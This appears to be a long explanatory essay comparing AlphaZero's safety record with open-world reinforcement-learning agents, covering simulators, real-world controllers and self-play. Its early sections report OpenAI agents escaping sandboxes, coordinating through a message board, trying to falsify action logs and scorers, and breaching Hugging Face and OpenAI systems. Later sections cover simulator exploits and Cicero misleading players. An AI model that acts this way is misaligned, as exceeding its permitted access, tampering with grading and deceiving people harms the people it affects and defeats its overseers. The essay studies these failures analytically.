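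Another task asked an agent to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post show a particular time. The site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, obtained wider control of the computer than its designers intended and used it to change the time. This satisfied the task as written, and the training algorithm rewarded it. A person given the same instruction would probably have reported that the site lacked the feature, but that answer would have received no reward.

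OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. Most of the cheating it found was simpler, such as looking up answers on public websites. According to the report, cheating is hard to separate from legitimate problem-solving, because users often want a capable agent to find unexpected shortcuts. AlphaZero's designers never had to make that distinction, since any shortcut available in chess was a legitimate way to play well.

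### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of this research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off the safeguards that customers' versions have. It placed each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents.

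METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified weakness and that any other route would fail. ExploitGym's creators, however, estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way.

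Agents with such tasks began looking for other routes. On 8 July some of them began leaving notes for other agents in a shared service that supplied software packages, and the notes grew into a message board. Over the following days, about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

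According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained complete control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. From 13 to 19 July they turned to OpenAI's own network and obtained administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. It later paused some of its training.

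OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This fits the coding experiments, where agents resorted to tricks when honest work earned too little. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

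The agents were probably trying to pass a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. Within hours, they had found a general way to produce the correct flag without exploiting the software. They didn't simply submit it, because some of them had read the published description of ExploitGym, which includes a check that the flag came from the intended weakness. They assumed that an automated scorer would check the logs of their actions and fail them. In fact, the flags alone would have earned a perfect score.

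Much of the agents' effort therefore went into trying to fool a check that did not exist. They tried to replace the target software with easier versions, alter the logs of their own actions, and interfere with the grading. Each attempt corresponds to a path in Everitt and colleagues' diagram that leads from an action to the reward through something other than the task. In the period it studied, METR saw none of these attempts fool the scorer. It found faked command results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small and obvious trials.

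The two accounts emphasize different motives. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver, and Fortune (2026) had described the agents in July as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In its evidence, many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so a solution would have been no use to them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a Redwood researcher's summary, reports that learning about the scorer was the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning, and that others wanted solutions or useful credentials.

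METR's account also has weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and expect that others remain. They also had to take the agents' written reasoning largely at face value. But the agents' messages and actions support the account, since the attack grew out of a project to understand and deceive the scorer.

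Some behaviour is hard to explain if each agent was only maximising its own score. Agents with little time left agreed to ruin their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. OpenAI believes the agents learned to cooperate from training in which they worked together through an official channel. Messages on the board then gave agents new goals, and some stopped working on their own tasks altogether. Many of the agents that joined the attack had noted in their reasoning that it was outside the scope of their task, and some had noted that it was unethical. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

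### Was it only a badly run test?

Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, thinks the public has misunderstood the incident. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he says it is "completely false" that the agents broke out, and calls the incident a total failure of the test environment. He says OpenAI removed its own safety controls, which he compares to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens, and that the thousand agents were one program running in parallel. He also rejects describing software as having intentions, and attributes the outcome to incompetence and negligence.

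Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics, takes a similar view in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026). He argues that if people don't specify what software may do, they shouldn't be surprised when it tries every option that leads to its goal. In his view, saying that the agents "went rogue" suggests that the companies could have done little about it.

Good evidence supports the charge of negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In later experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure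 could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use.

Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's analysis of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while working out what it could do. This supports Kaplan's objection to science-fiction language. The same behavior would also be expected from the indifferent system Byrnes describes, which causes damage only where damage helps.

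Other evidence suggests that the test was not solely at fault. The instructions set a limit, and the agents' reasoning shows that many understood it and carried on. The sandbox was faulty, but the agents had to find previously unknown flaws to get out. Most importantly, OpenAI's review found that probing the surroundings had earned reward in training and had become more frequent before the test began. METR's investigation did not cover training, so this finding rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

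OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. Outside tests, though, people often ask for things that can't be done as they describe. Desai lists break-ins in 2026 by Anthropic's and Google's models as well as OpenAI's. METR had also reported in May that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively when their tasks were hard.

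Kaplan is right that 1,200 copies of nearly the same program are not 1,200 independent offenders, just as ten similar board-game programs do not provide ten independent clean records. The incident is closer to one observation of how these models behave under pressure when there is a gap in their containment. It is informative because an indifferent system had ample opportunity to misbehave, while AlphaZero had none.

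His explanation also gives no reason to extend AlphaZero's record to open-world agents. If a poor environment explains what OpenAI's agents did, then the chess board can explain AlphaZero's safety record. An environment like that is also hard to reproduce for useful work. OpenAI had connected its sandboxes to the package service because agents that write software need packages, and the agents used that service to reach one another and the internet.

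## Exact simulators, resets and the cost of a mistake

The chess board limited what AlphaZero could affect, and its mistakes did no lasting harm. When the program lost a game, the software set up the pieces again and started a new one.

### Free trials and fresh starts

AlphaZero's games ran on an exact simulator, so a move tried during a search led to the same position it would have produced on a real board. The program could try a move, look at the consequences, take it back and try another, 800 times before choosing one to play. Practice was also fast. The 44 million games that AlphaZero played in nine hours would take about 5,000 years if played one after another at an hour each.

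Learning by trial and error requires errors, and some of AlphaZero's came from random noise deliberately added to its search. Its losses in practice games don't count against its safety record because they harmed nobody. Outside games, errors can end the learning. *Safe-by-Design in Engineering*, a comparison of engineering disciplines, describes this as the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning in aircraft control. The system has to make mistakes to learn, but it cannot make one so big that the learning stops.

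Suppose that each trial carries a probability ε of a mistake that nobody can undo, such as a wrecked aircraft or a deleted archive. Without resets, the probability that an agent is still learning after n trials is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the chance ε of a ruinous mistake is one in a thousand per trial, the chance of making none is 37% over 1,000 independent trials and about one in 22,000 over 10,000. With resets, the agent loses about one game in a thousand and carries on. Resets also let an agent learn by trial which actions are ruinous. An agent without them can learn this safely only from people who already know, or from a model that predicts the damage correctly.

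### Planning with a learned model

DeepMind's MuZero, the successor that had to learn how its games unfold, shows what happens when a learned model replaces an exact one. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, AlphaZero's search used the rules in three places: to work out the position after each move, to exclude illegal moves, and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero's search does all three with a neural network. One part of it turns what the program observes into a list of numbers, the hidden state s⁰. Another part, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action a and predicts the reward r and the next state:

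rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

A third part estimates the value of each state and the probabilities of the next moves. Training adjusts the model only to predict rewards, values and moves accurately, so a hidden state need not resemble a chess position. MuZero can consult the real game to check which moves are legal in the current position, but not deeper in the search. Its search can continue past the end of a game, where the network has to keep predicting the same result.

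In Go, MuZero's search with a learned model matched a search that used the exact rules, even with ten seconds of thinking time per move, a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari video games, longer searches helped much less, and the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model was less accurate for Atari.

Errors in a learned model accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and any error makes the later predictions wrong, a five-step plan is right 95% of the time and a fifty-step plan 61%. Planning also tends to select plans that the model overrates. Suppose ten plans are all worth 5, and the model independently rates each either 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability. The chance that it overrates at least one is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. The plan with the highest rating will almost always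 be rated 7 and be worth 5, even though the model's errors average zero.

The errors also grow when a plan departs from past behaviour: *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the model was less accurate for ways of playing unlike those that had produced its training data. MuZero limits the effect of these errors by searching mostly among moves its network already rates as likely, but this also limits how much planning can improve its play. In the Atari game Breakout, planning with the learned model never did better than playing the network's preferred moves without any search.

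None of this made MuZero unsafe. It played real games after each search, so the true result corrected its model, and a bad prediction could lose it at most one game.

### Agents that exploited their simulators

A simulator written by people can also misrepresent the world. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment the hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Agents that strayed too far from the play area received −10. The seekers had to stand still at the start of each game while the hiders prepared. Agents could push objects around and lock them in place, but earned nothing for doing so.

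After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in by ramp, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and "surf" to the shelter. The simulator let an agent move itself even when it was off the ground, and any box it gripped moved with it. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

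Baker and colleagues list box surfing among several unwanted exploits, along with hiders who fled the play area behind a shield of boxes and agents who used errors in the simulated physics. Box surfing satisfied the reward as written, since the seekers did find the hiders, but it was useless outside the simulator, where nobody can ride a box by pushing on themselves. Baker and colleagues warn that reward is a poor guide to what agents have learned when both sides are improving, so they also tracked how far the boxes moved and how many were locked. Testers who had stopped at 100 million games would have missed box surfing.

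In this experiment people had written the simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, had a neural network learn one instead. In a task from the video game Doom, an agent had to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counted as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the network to predict what would happen next, including whether the agent would die. They then trained the agent's small controller, which had 1,088 parameters, entirely on the network's predictions.

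In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could see the model's entire internal state, as if a player could read the game's memory. The controller also did best in situations that random play had rarely reached, where the model had little data and its predictions were often wrong.

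Their remedy was to make the model's predictions more random, using a setting called the temperature. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it over 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
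| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The controller earned an almost perfect score and then did worse than random play in the real game. Scores inside the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so they could not show that 1.15 was the best setting. The researchers could find it only by playing the real game, where mistakes did no harm. If each real trial had put a patient or a power station at risk, they would have needed another way to choose the temperature.

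Training inside learned models has since become a standard technique. *DreamTest* (2026) describes how the Dreamer family of agents does it. A network infers a hidden state from real observations and learns to predict that state without them. It can then generate whole episodes for the agent to practise on without using the real environment. The danger that Ha and Schmidhuber encountered remains, because the 2026 proof shows that planning with an imperfect model can fail even when the reward is exact.

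*DreamTest* instead trains such a model to predict from a starting configuration whether an already trained agent will fail, so that testers can search for dangerous cases without running each one. Mistakes matter less in this role. If the model wrongly predicts a failure, testers can find out by running the case. Missed failures are more serious because nobody will think to check them.

### Cooling, plasma and balloons

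Some reinforcement learning systems have run on real equipment, and their record there also appears to be clean. The most often cited case is the cooling of Google's data centres. Silver and Sutton cite a 2016 DeepMind announcement that reported a 40% cut in the cooling bill. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts the effect of possible settings and picks the one that uses the least energy within safety limits. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to count the case unless a public primary source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning. The controller might instead have used predictive control, choosing the best option from a model's forecasts.

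A similar but better-documented system controlled the cooling of two other sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a paper from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, describes its core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The reward for each five-minute step was the negative of the energy used. The agent chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run.

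The agent had no simulator and learned from the plants' own records, which grew by about 10,000 examples a month. The researchers retrained it every day. At each step it considered 100,000 combinations of settings, all within fixed ranges. A group of neural networks then predicted how each combination would affect 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. If the networks' average prediction for a quantity is μ, the spread of their predictions is σ and the limit is u, the agent kept a combination only if

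μ + ασ ≤ u

where α sets the degree of caution. Suppose that α is 2 and that some water must stay below 10 degrees. A combination with a predicted temperature of 9.2 and a spread of 0.5 fails the test, because 9.2 + 1.0 is 10.2. One with a prediction of 9.5 and a spread of 0.1 passes at 9.7, although its predicted temperature is higher.

The agent usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In Doom, by contrast, the controller exploited the places its model knew least about. Occasionally the agent tried a more uncertain combination to gather data, but only one that had passed the test. This protection is incomplete because all the networks can agree and still be wrong. Luo and colleagues write that they could not guarantee that future readings would stay within the limits, considered small violations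 acceptable, and made manual adjustments when necessary.

The building's own control system checked every action and could change it before passing it to the machines. It could also switch back to its normal controller, and during the trial the agent and the normal controller ran the plant on alternate days. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The economics survey accepts these trials as evidence, but notes that they were two experiments and not a lasting rollout.

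Controlling plasma in fusion research is a faster and more delicate problem. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a very hot gas, in place. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a network to control all 19 magnetic coils of a research tokamak in Lausanne. The reward combined several targets, such as the plasma's current, position and shape, into one number per time step.

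The researchers trained the network entirely in a simulator that they knew modelled the physics poorly in certain conditions. They therefore penalized the network and ended the run whenever it entered those conditions, a technique they call "learned-region avoidance". They taught it operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil, the same way. They also varied uncertain properties of the plasma from run to run and added the delays and noise of real sensors, so that the network would not depend on one exact version of the simulator.

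The network learned nothing further on the real machine. A conventional controller formed the plasma and, after less than a tenth of a second, handed over to the network, which sent commands 10,000 times a second. The whole experiment lasted about a second, so a person could hardly have corrected it. People controlled it beforehand by choosing the targets, the penalties and the moment of handover. In the first test, Degrave and colleagues wanted the current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the edge of the plasma within 2 centimetres. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. The network also held two separate plasmas in the machine at once for 200 milliseconds.

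The third case involved balloons that Loon, a company owned by Google's parent, flew in the stratosphere to provide internet access. Marc Bellemare and colleagues described a controller for them in *Nature* in 2020. It earned reward for staying within 50 kilometres of a ground station, and could only rise, sink or stay at the same height to find a wind blowing the right way. The researchers trained it in a simulator built from past weather records, with random variations added because the records were imperfect. In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, it kept balloons near their stations better than Loon's previous algorithm. Bellemare and colleagues present the task as one that human intervention could not handle, so the safety of the flights rested mainly on the short list of actions and on the fact that a wrong one did little harm, since a balloon that drifts off course can usually find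 a wind to bring it back.

### Learning or engineering?

The cooling experiment is the clearest evidence on whether learning kept these systems safe. An agent could have maximized its reward by switching off every machine and letting the clinic overheat, because the reward was highest when the plant used no energy. The limits and the building's own checks would have stopped even an agent that pursued only reward, so we can infer little from the clean record, or from AlphaZero's, about what either agent had learned to pursue.

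Learning did contribute something to safety. In the cooling system, learned networks predicted which settings would break the limits. In the tokamak, the trained network had learned to stay within limits, and it did so on a machine it had never controlled. Advocates of experience-driven learning can fairly say that a learner will carry restrictions from a simulator to reality. But in both cases engineers first had to know the restrictions and write them down.

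A direct test would run the same controllers without their limits, which no plant operator would allow. The closest experiments are hide-and-seek and Doom, where the agents used whatever flaws they found. Mistakes by the three field systems could have physical consequences, but like AlphaZero these systems had limited reach. The cooling agent controlled 12 settings and the tokamak network 19 voltages, and neither could use them to change the recorded reward. Their record is good evidence that engineers can make reinforcement learning safe in narrow physical tasks.

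### Rich simulations and the "big world"

One way to train more general agents without real mistakes is to build richer simulators. Ineffable Intelligence's investors expect its agent to learn in a purpose-built world. Richard Sutton, who wrote the "era of experience" essay with Ineffable's founder and now has his own company, Oak Lab, takes a different view. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his cofounder and former student, call synthetic data "a big mistake". They defend the "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. If they are right, an agent's knowledge can only be approximate, and it has to keep learning as long as it acts.

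*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tries to state the hypothesis in a form that holds for an agent of any capacity, not only for agents limited by present computers. Earlier versions imposed an artificial limit on the agent's size, while this one derives the limit from the agent being part of its environment. A simple count illustrates the idea. An agent with n bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ states. A world that contains the agent and one more independent bit has 2ⁿ⁺¹ states, so the agent cannot have a separate state for each state of the world, and adding memory to the agent enlarges the world too.

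Simulators can still be useful despite the counting argument, since a simulator needs to be right only about what matters for the task. MuZero's hidden states leave out anything that doesn't help to predict play. The tokamak simulator modelled the plasma only in enough detail to predict its shape and current, and the controller still worked on the real machine. The researchers could leave things out because they knew which quantities mattered, but the designers of a general agent would have to decide what to leave out before anyone knew what tasks it would take on. The hypothesis is a premise for research that no measurement yet supports, and Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in it.

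If they are right, training a general agent poses a safety problem whether it learns in a simulator or in the real world. A richer simulator contains more code and so more flaws for an agent to exploit. It also runs on a real computer, from which agents can escape, as OpenAI's did. An agent trained in it would also meet situations that the simulator left out or got wrong. An agent that kept learning in the real world would avoid much of that mismatch, but it would make its mistakes there. Silver and Sutton expect such an agent to correct its model of the world as it learns. That works for errors people can put right, but if an action is irreversible, the correction comes too late. They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts on its own for long periods.

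Silver and Sutton see the slowness of the real world as one safeguard, because a drug trial takes time no matter how clever the agent that designed it is. At the 10,000 examples a month in the cooling data, an agent would need more than 360 years to collect as many examples as AlphaZero played games of chess. Collecting data this slowly delays learning, but it also gives developers a reason to prefer simulators or to run thousands of copies of an agent at once.

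Luo and colleagues' agent kept learning on real equipment, with new training every day, and caused no reported harm. It could do so because the engineers had listed 24 quantities to keep within limits and had a conventional controller ready to take over. An agent that handles email, payments and code has no such list, and often no conventional controller to replace it.

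## Opponents in self-play and people in the world

AlphaZero's practice games did no harm partly because no people took part in them. The program trained only by playing against itself, yet what it learned also worked against Stockfish, which it had not faced in training. An agent that handles email and payments will deal with people it did not encounter in training. Whether self-play could prepare it for them depends on why self-play was enough for chess.

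### A guarantee for two opponents

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to every such game with finitely many strategies. Let A be the table of the first player's payoffs, and let x and y be the probabilities with which the two players choose their strategies. Then

max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy = v

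On the left, the first player commits to a mixture x and the opponent makes the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. By the theorem, both sides equal v, the value of the game, so the order makes no difference. In a balanced game v is zero, so a player who uses the best x cannot lose on average, even against a perfect opponent who knows x in advance. When both players use such strategies, neither can gain by changing alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

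If a win with rock counts double in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Against an opponent who always plays rock, paper wins 1 point half the time and scissors loses 2 points a quarter of the time, so the average is 0. It is also 0 against an opponent who always plays paper or always plays scissors. The equilibrium only protects a player from losing on average. Someone who noticed that the opponent always plays rock could play paper every time and win a point a round.

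Self-play tends towards this equilibrium because each copy of the program learns to exploit the other's weaknesses. If a program plays rock too often, its copy learns to play more paper, and the losses push the program away from rock. Simple self-play can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back, so many algorithms average over past strategies or keep old versions as opponents. With such precautions, self-play could in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough memory and computing power, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). The program needs no information about its future opponents, because none of them can exploit the equilibrium strategy.

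Real programs only approximate the equilibrium, and researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs with unusual play. But the theorem explains why a chess program's copy of itself is a good enough training opponent. That explanation applies only to two players with exactly opposed interests.

### A convention that fails with a stranger

Suppose two cooks share a ring-shaped kitchen. If both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, they deliver a soup and each earns 1 point. If they walk in opposite directions, they block each other and earn nothing.

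A program that trains with its own copy starts by walking clockwise with some probability p. Clockwise then succeeds with probability p, and anticlockwise with probability 1 − p. If p starts at 0.51, clockwise earns slightly more, so training raises p, which makes clockwise better still, until p reaches 1. If p starts at 0.49, training lowers it to 0. Either way, the program ends up with a perfect score with its copy.

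If we pair two programs from separate training runs, they will have opposite conventions half the time, so their average score is 0.5, the same as two cooks would get by tossing coins. With four independent conventions of this kind, the programs would agree on all of them one time in 16. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because even if separate runs find different equilibrium strategies, each is still safe against the other.

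*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two example games to explain why a self-trained agent that expects the other player to play like itself is safe in competition but vulnerable to its partner's mistakes in cooperation. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a move that it expects to earn 3 points, and it gets 7 when its opponent errs. In the cooperative game, it aims for 8 points but gets 1, the worst result available, when its partner errs.

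### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy allows a direct comparison because it has two-player and seven-player versions. Players fight for control of Europe, and the first to hold 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. Everyone reveals their orders simultaneously. One unit can support another's attack, but only if its order exactly matches the move the other unit makes. In the seven-player game, players need allies to make progress, although only one can win outright.

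Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play on a version of Diplomacy without messages between players. They first tested it on the two-player variant, France against Austria, in 26 games with top human players, who could practise against it beforehand as much as they liked. DORA scored 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. It was stronger than the best people but not close to a perfect equilibrium, since a program trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of games.

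In the seven-player game, one program played against six copies of another. If the two programs were equally strong, the lone one would get one seventh of the score, or 14.3%. DipNet and SearchBot, both earlier programs, learned from records of human games.

| Lone program | Six copies of | Score of the lone program |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
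| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |

DORA did worse than an equal share among six SearchBots, and SearchBot did far worse among six DORAs. Two runs of DORA that differed only in their random starting point were also poor partners for each other. In one pairing, the program from the separate run scored 3.2%. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play had settled on an equilibrium very different from the one people use. The seven-player game is zero-sum, but that is not enough for the guarantee, because with more than two players a player's result depends on whom the others choose to help.

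These opponents were programs, so the results only suggest how DORA would do among people. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a program by self-play that started from human games, and it scored 36.3% among six SearchBots. The 2022 Diplomacy paper took this further. Its program, Diplodocus, chose moves to maximise

expected result − λ × (distance from human play)

where the distance measures how far the program's move probabilities are from those of a model that imitates people. With λ at zero this is ordinary self-play, and with a very large λ it is imitation. In a 200-game tournament with people, the two versions of Diplodocus both scored higher on average than every other participant who played more than two games. Human data supplied the conventions, and self-play made the program stronger within them.

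### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested the cooking problem on people. They built a simple version of the video game Overcooked with five kitchens, one of them a ring. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for a shared 20 points. Some agents learned by self-play or by playing within a small population of learning agents. Others trained with a model that imitated people, which the researchers built from about 16 recorded games per kitchen.

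The self-trained agents scored much lower with a separate imitation of a human player than with their own copies, and struggled to match an agent that simply imitated people. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied for the lead in the other two.

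In the ring-shaped kitchen, the self-trained agents usually expected movement in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen they used only one of two pots, and stood waiting for its soup while their human partner filled the other. People learned to work around these habits, which may explain why the gap was smaller than in simulation. The study's evidence is less firm than its summary suggests. The researchers excluded 41 games, many because the participant seemed to be testing the agent by getting in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over plain self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

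Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, provide good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without human data. They trained 32 agents in separate self-play runs and kept three versions of each, from the start, middle and end of training. Then they trained a new agent to cooperate with all 96. Agents from different runs had different conventions, and the early versions played badly. Since these partners no longer learned, the new agent had to adapt to them.

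In a study with 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute games, this agent delivered more soups than agents trained by plain self-play, in a population, or with a model of human players. People also preferred it as a partner. The weak partners in its training mattered most, and without these earlier versions, the agent's average with an imitation human fell from 10.6 soups to 4.7.

Later work supports the view that self-play teaches agents too few conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that in the ring kitchen, the convention learned through pure self-play suited only half of the situations where conventions mattered. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners, and its agents scored higher than agents trained with earlier methods when paired with programs that imitated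 human players.

Training an agent with varied partners does not teach it to accommodate a preference that none of them has. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, in a kitchen where tomatoes are further away. Every self-trained partner makes onion soup because it earns points faster, so an agent trained with those partners spoils the person's tomato soup. The agent adapts to how people move, but it was trained as if they all wanted to maximize the same reward. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that an agent will respect its partner's preferences or welfare.

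### Sportsmanship as a penalty

A program that is rewarded only for winning has a reason to break human norms that conflict with winning. In motor racing, for example, drivers may touch each other occasionally, but stewards penalise contact that they judge unfair, and their judgement depends on the circumstances. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Sony AI dealt with this problem when they built Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that races in a realistic PlayStation game.

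Their basic reward was for progress along the track, with penalties for leaving it or hitting a wall. That was not enough to make the program race, because it could earn the reward by following a fast car without risking a pass. They added a reward for gaining ground on opponents and an equal penalty for losing it, so that the program could not earn points by repeatedly passing and falling back.

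Collisions were harder to handle because the game reported contact between cars but not who was to blame. The more precisely the team tried to define blame, the more the stewards and test drivers complained that the program was too aggressive. For the final races they penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and added extra penalties for likely offences. One of these penalised hitting a car from behind in proportion to the square of the difference in speed, so a bump at a difference of 10 metres a second was penalised 25 times as heavily as one at 2. The program became notably more aggressive when the researchers removed parts of these penalties, and timid when they raised the general penalty too far.

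Wurman and colleagues also found self-play alone inadequate for training their racing program, Sophy. A person may brake for a corner slightly earlier than the program would, and a program that has raced only against itself will run into the back of the car. An opponent's mistake helps you in chess, but on the track it can earn you a penalty. The team therefore trained Sophy against a mixture of its earlier versions and the game's slower built-in drivers. The mixture had to be balanced, because training against only the built-in drivers made Sophy too aggressive.

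In July 2021 a team of four Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best players, 86 points to 70. After further training and changes to the opponents, Sophy won the October rematch 104 to 52. In the longest race, Sophy still received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

Sophy is encouraging evidence that designers can add a norm to a competitive learner. They needed several attempts, and people judged the results at every stage, including a committee that chose which trained version would race. A racing steward has few offences to consider, whereas ordinary business has far more norms.

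### Cicero and its allies

Diplomacy with messages tests honesty, a norm whose violations are harder to detect. Players negotiate in private and may lie. In November 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which plays this full version of the game in English. Its language model was trained on messages from about 40,000 online games. A separate planning module, trained by self-play with a penalty for departing from human play, predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves. The language model then wrote messages to fit the planned moves.

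Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know it was a program. It scored more than twice its opponents' average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

In their paper in *Science*, Cicero's developers described it as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. They had trained its language model to describe the moves Cicero planned to make, and one of them said publicly that it would never deliberately backstab anyone. They accepted that Cicero could promise something, recalculate, and then do something else.

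Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues dispute this account in their survey *AI deception* (2024). In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England protection if anyone entered that sea, and told Germany that England believed it. In another, after ten minutes offline, Cicero told a player who asked where it had been that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues also argue that a program deceives its allies if it drops agreements when its plans change, whatever it planned when it made them. Meta replied that Cicero was purely a research project, trained solely to play Diplomacy.

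The dispute is partly about what counts as honesty. If it means that each message matches the plan at the time of sending, broken promises do not count against Cicero, but the message to England does, because Cicero had already agreed with Germany to do the opposite. The examples show that Cicero misled players, but they come from selected conversations and don't establish how often it did. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. They concluded in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) that Cicero won through better tactics, while people were better at deceiving and persuading.

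The two kinds of training probably led to different behaviors. The remark about a girlfriend gained Cicero nothing obvious in the game, and people write such things in online chats, so imitation is the more likely source. A planner rewarded for winning should be expected to abandon an ally when the position changes. Cicero's developers made its messages follow its plans, but its reward did not depend on whether its plans matched its earlier messages.

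### Language models that train against each other

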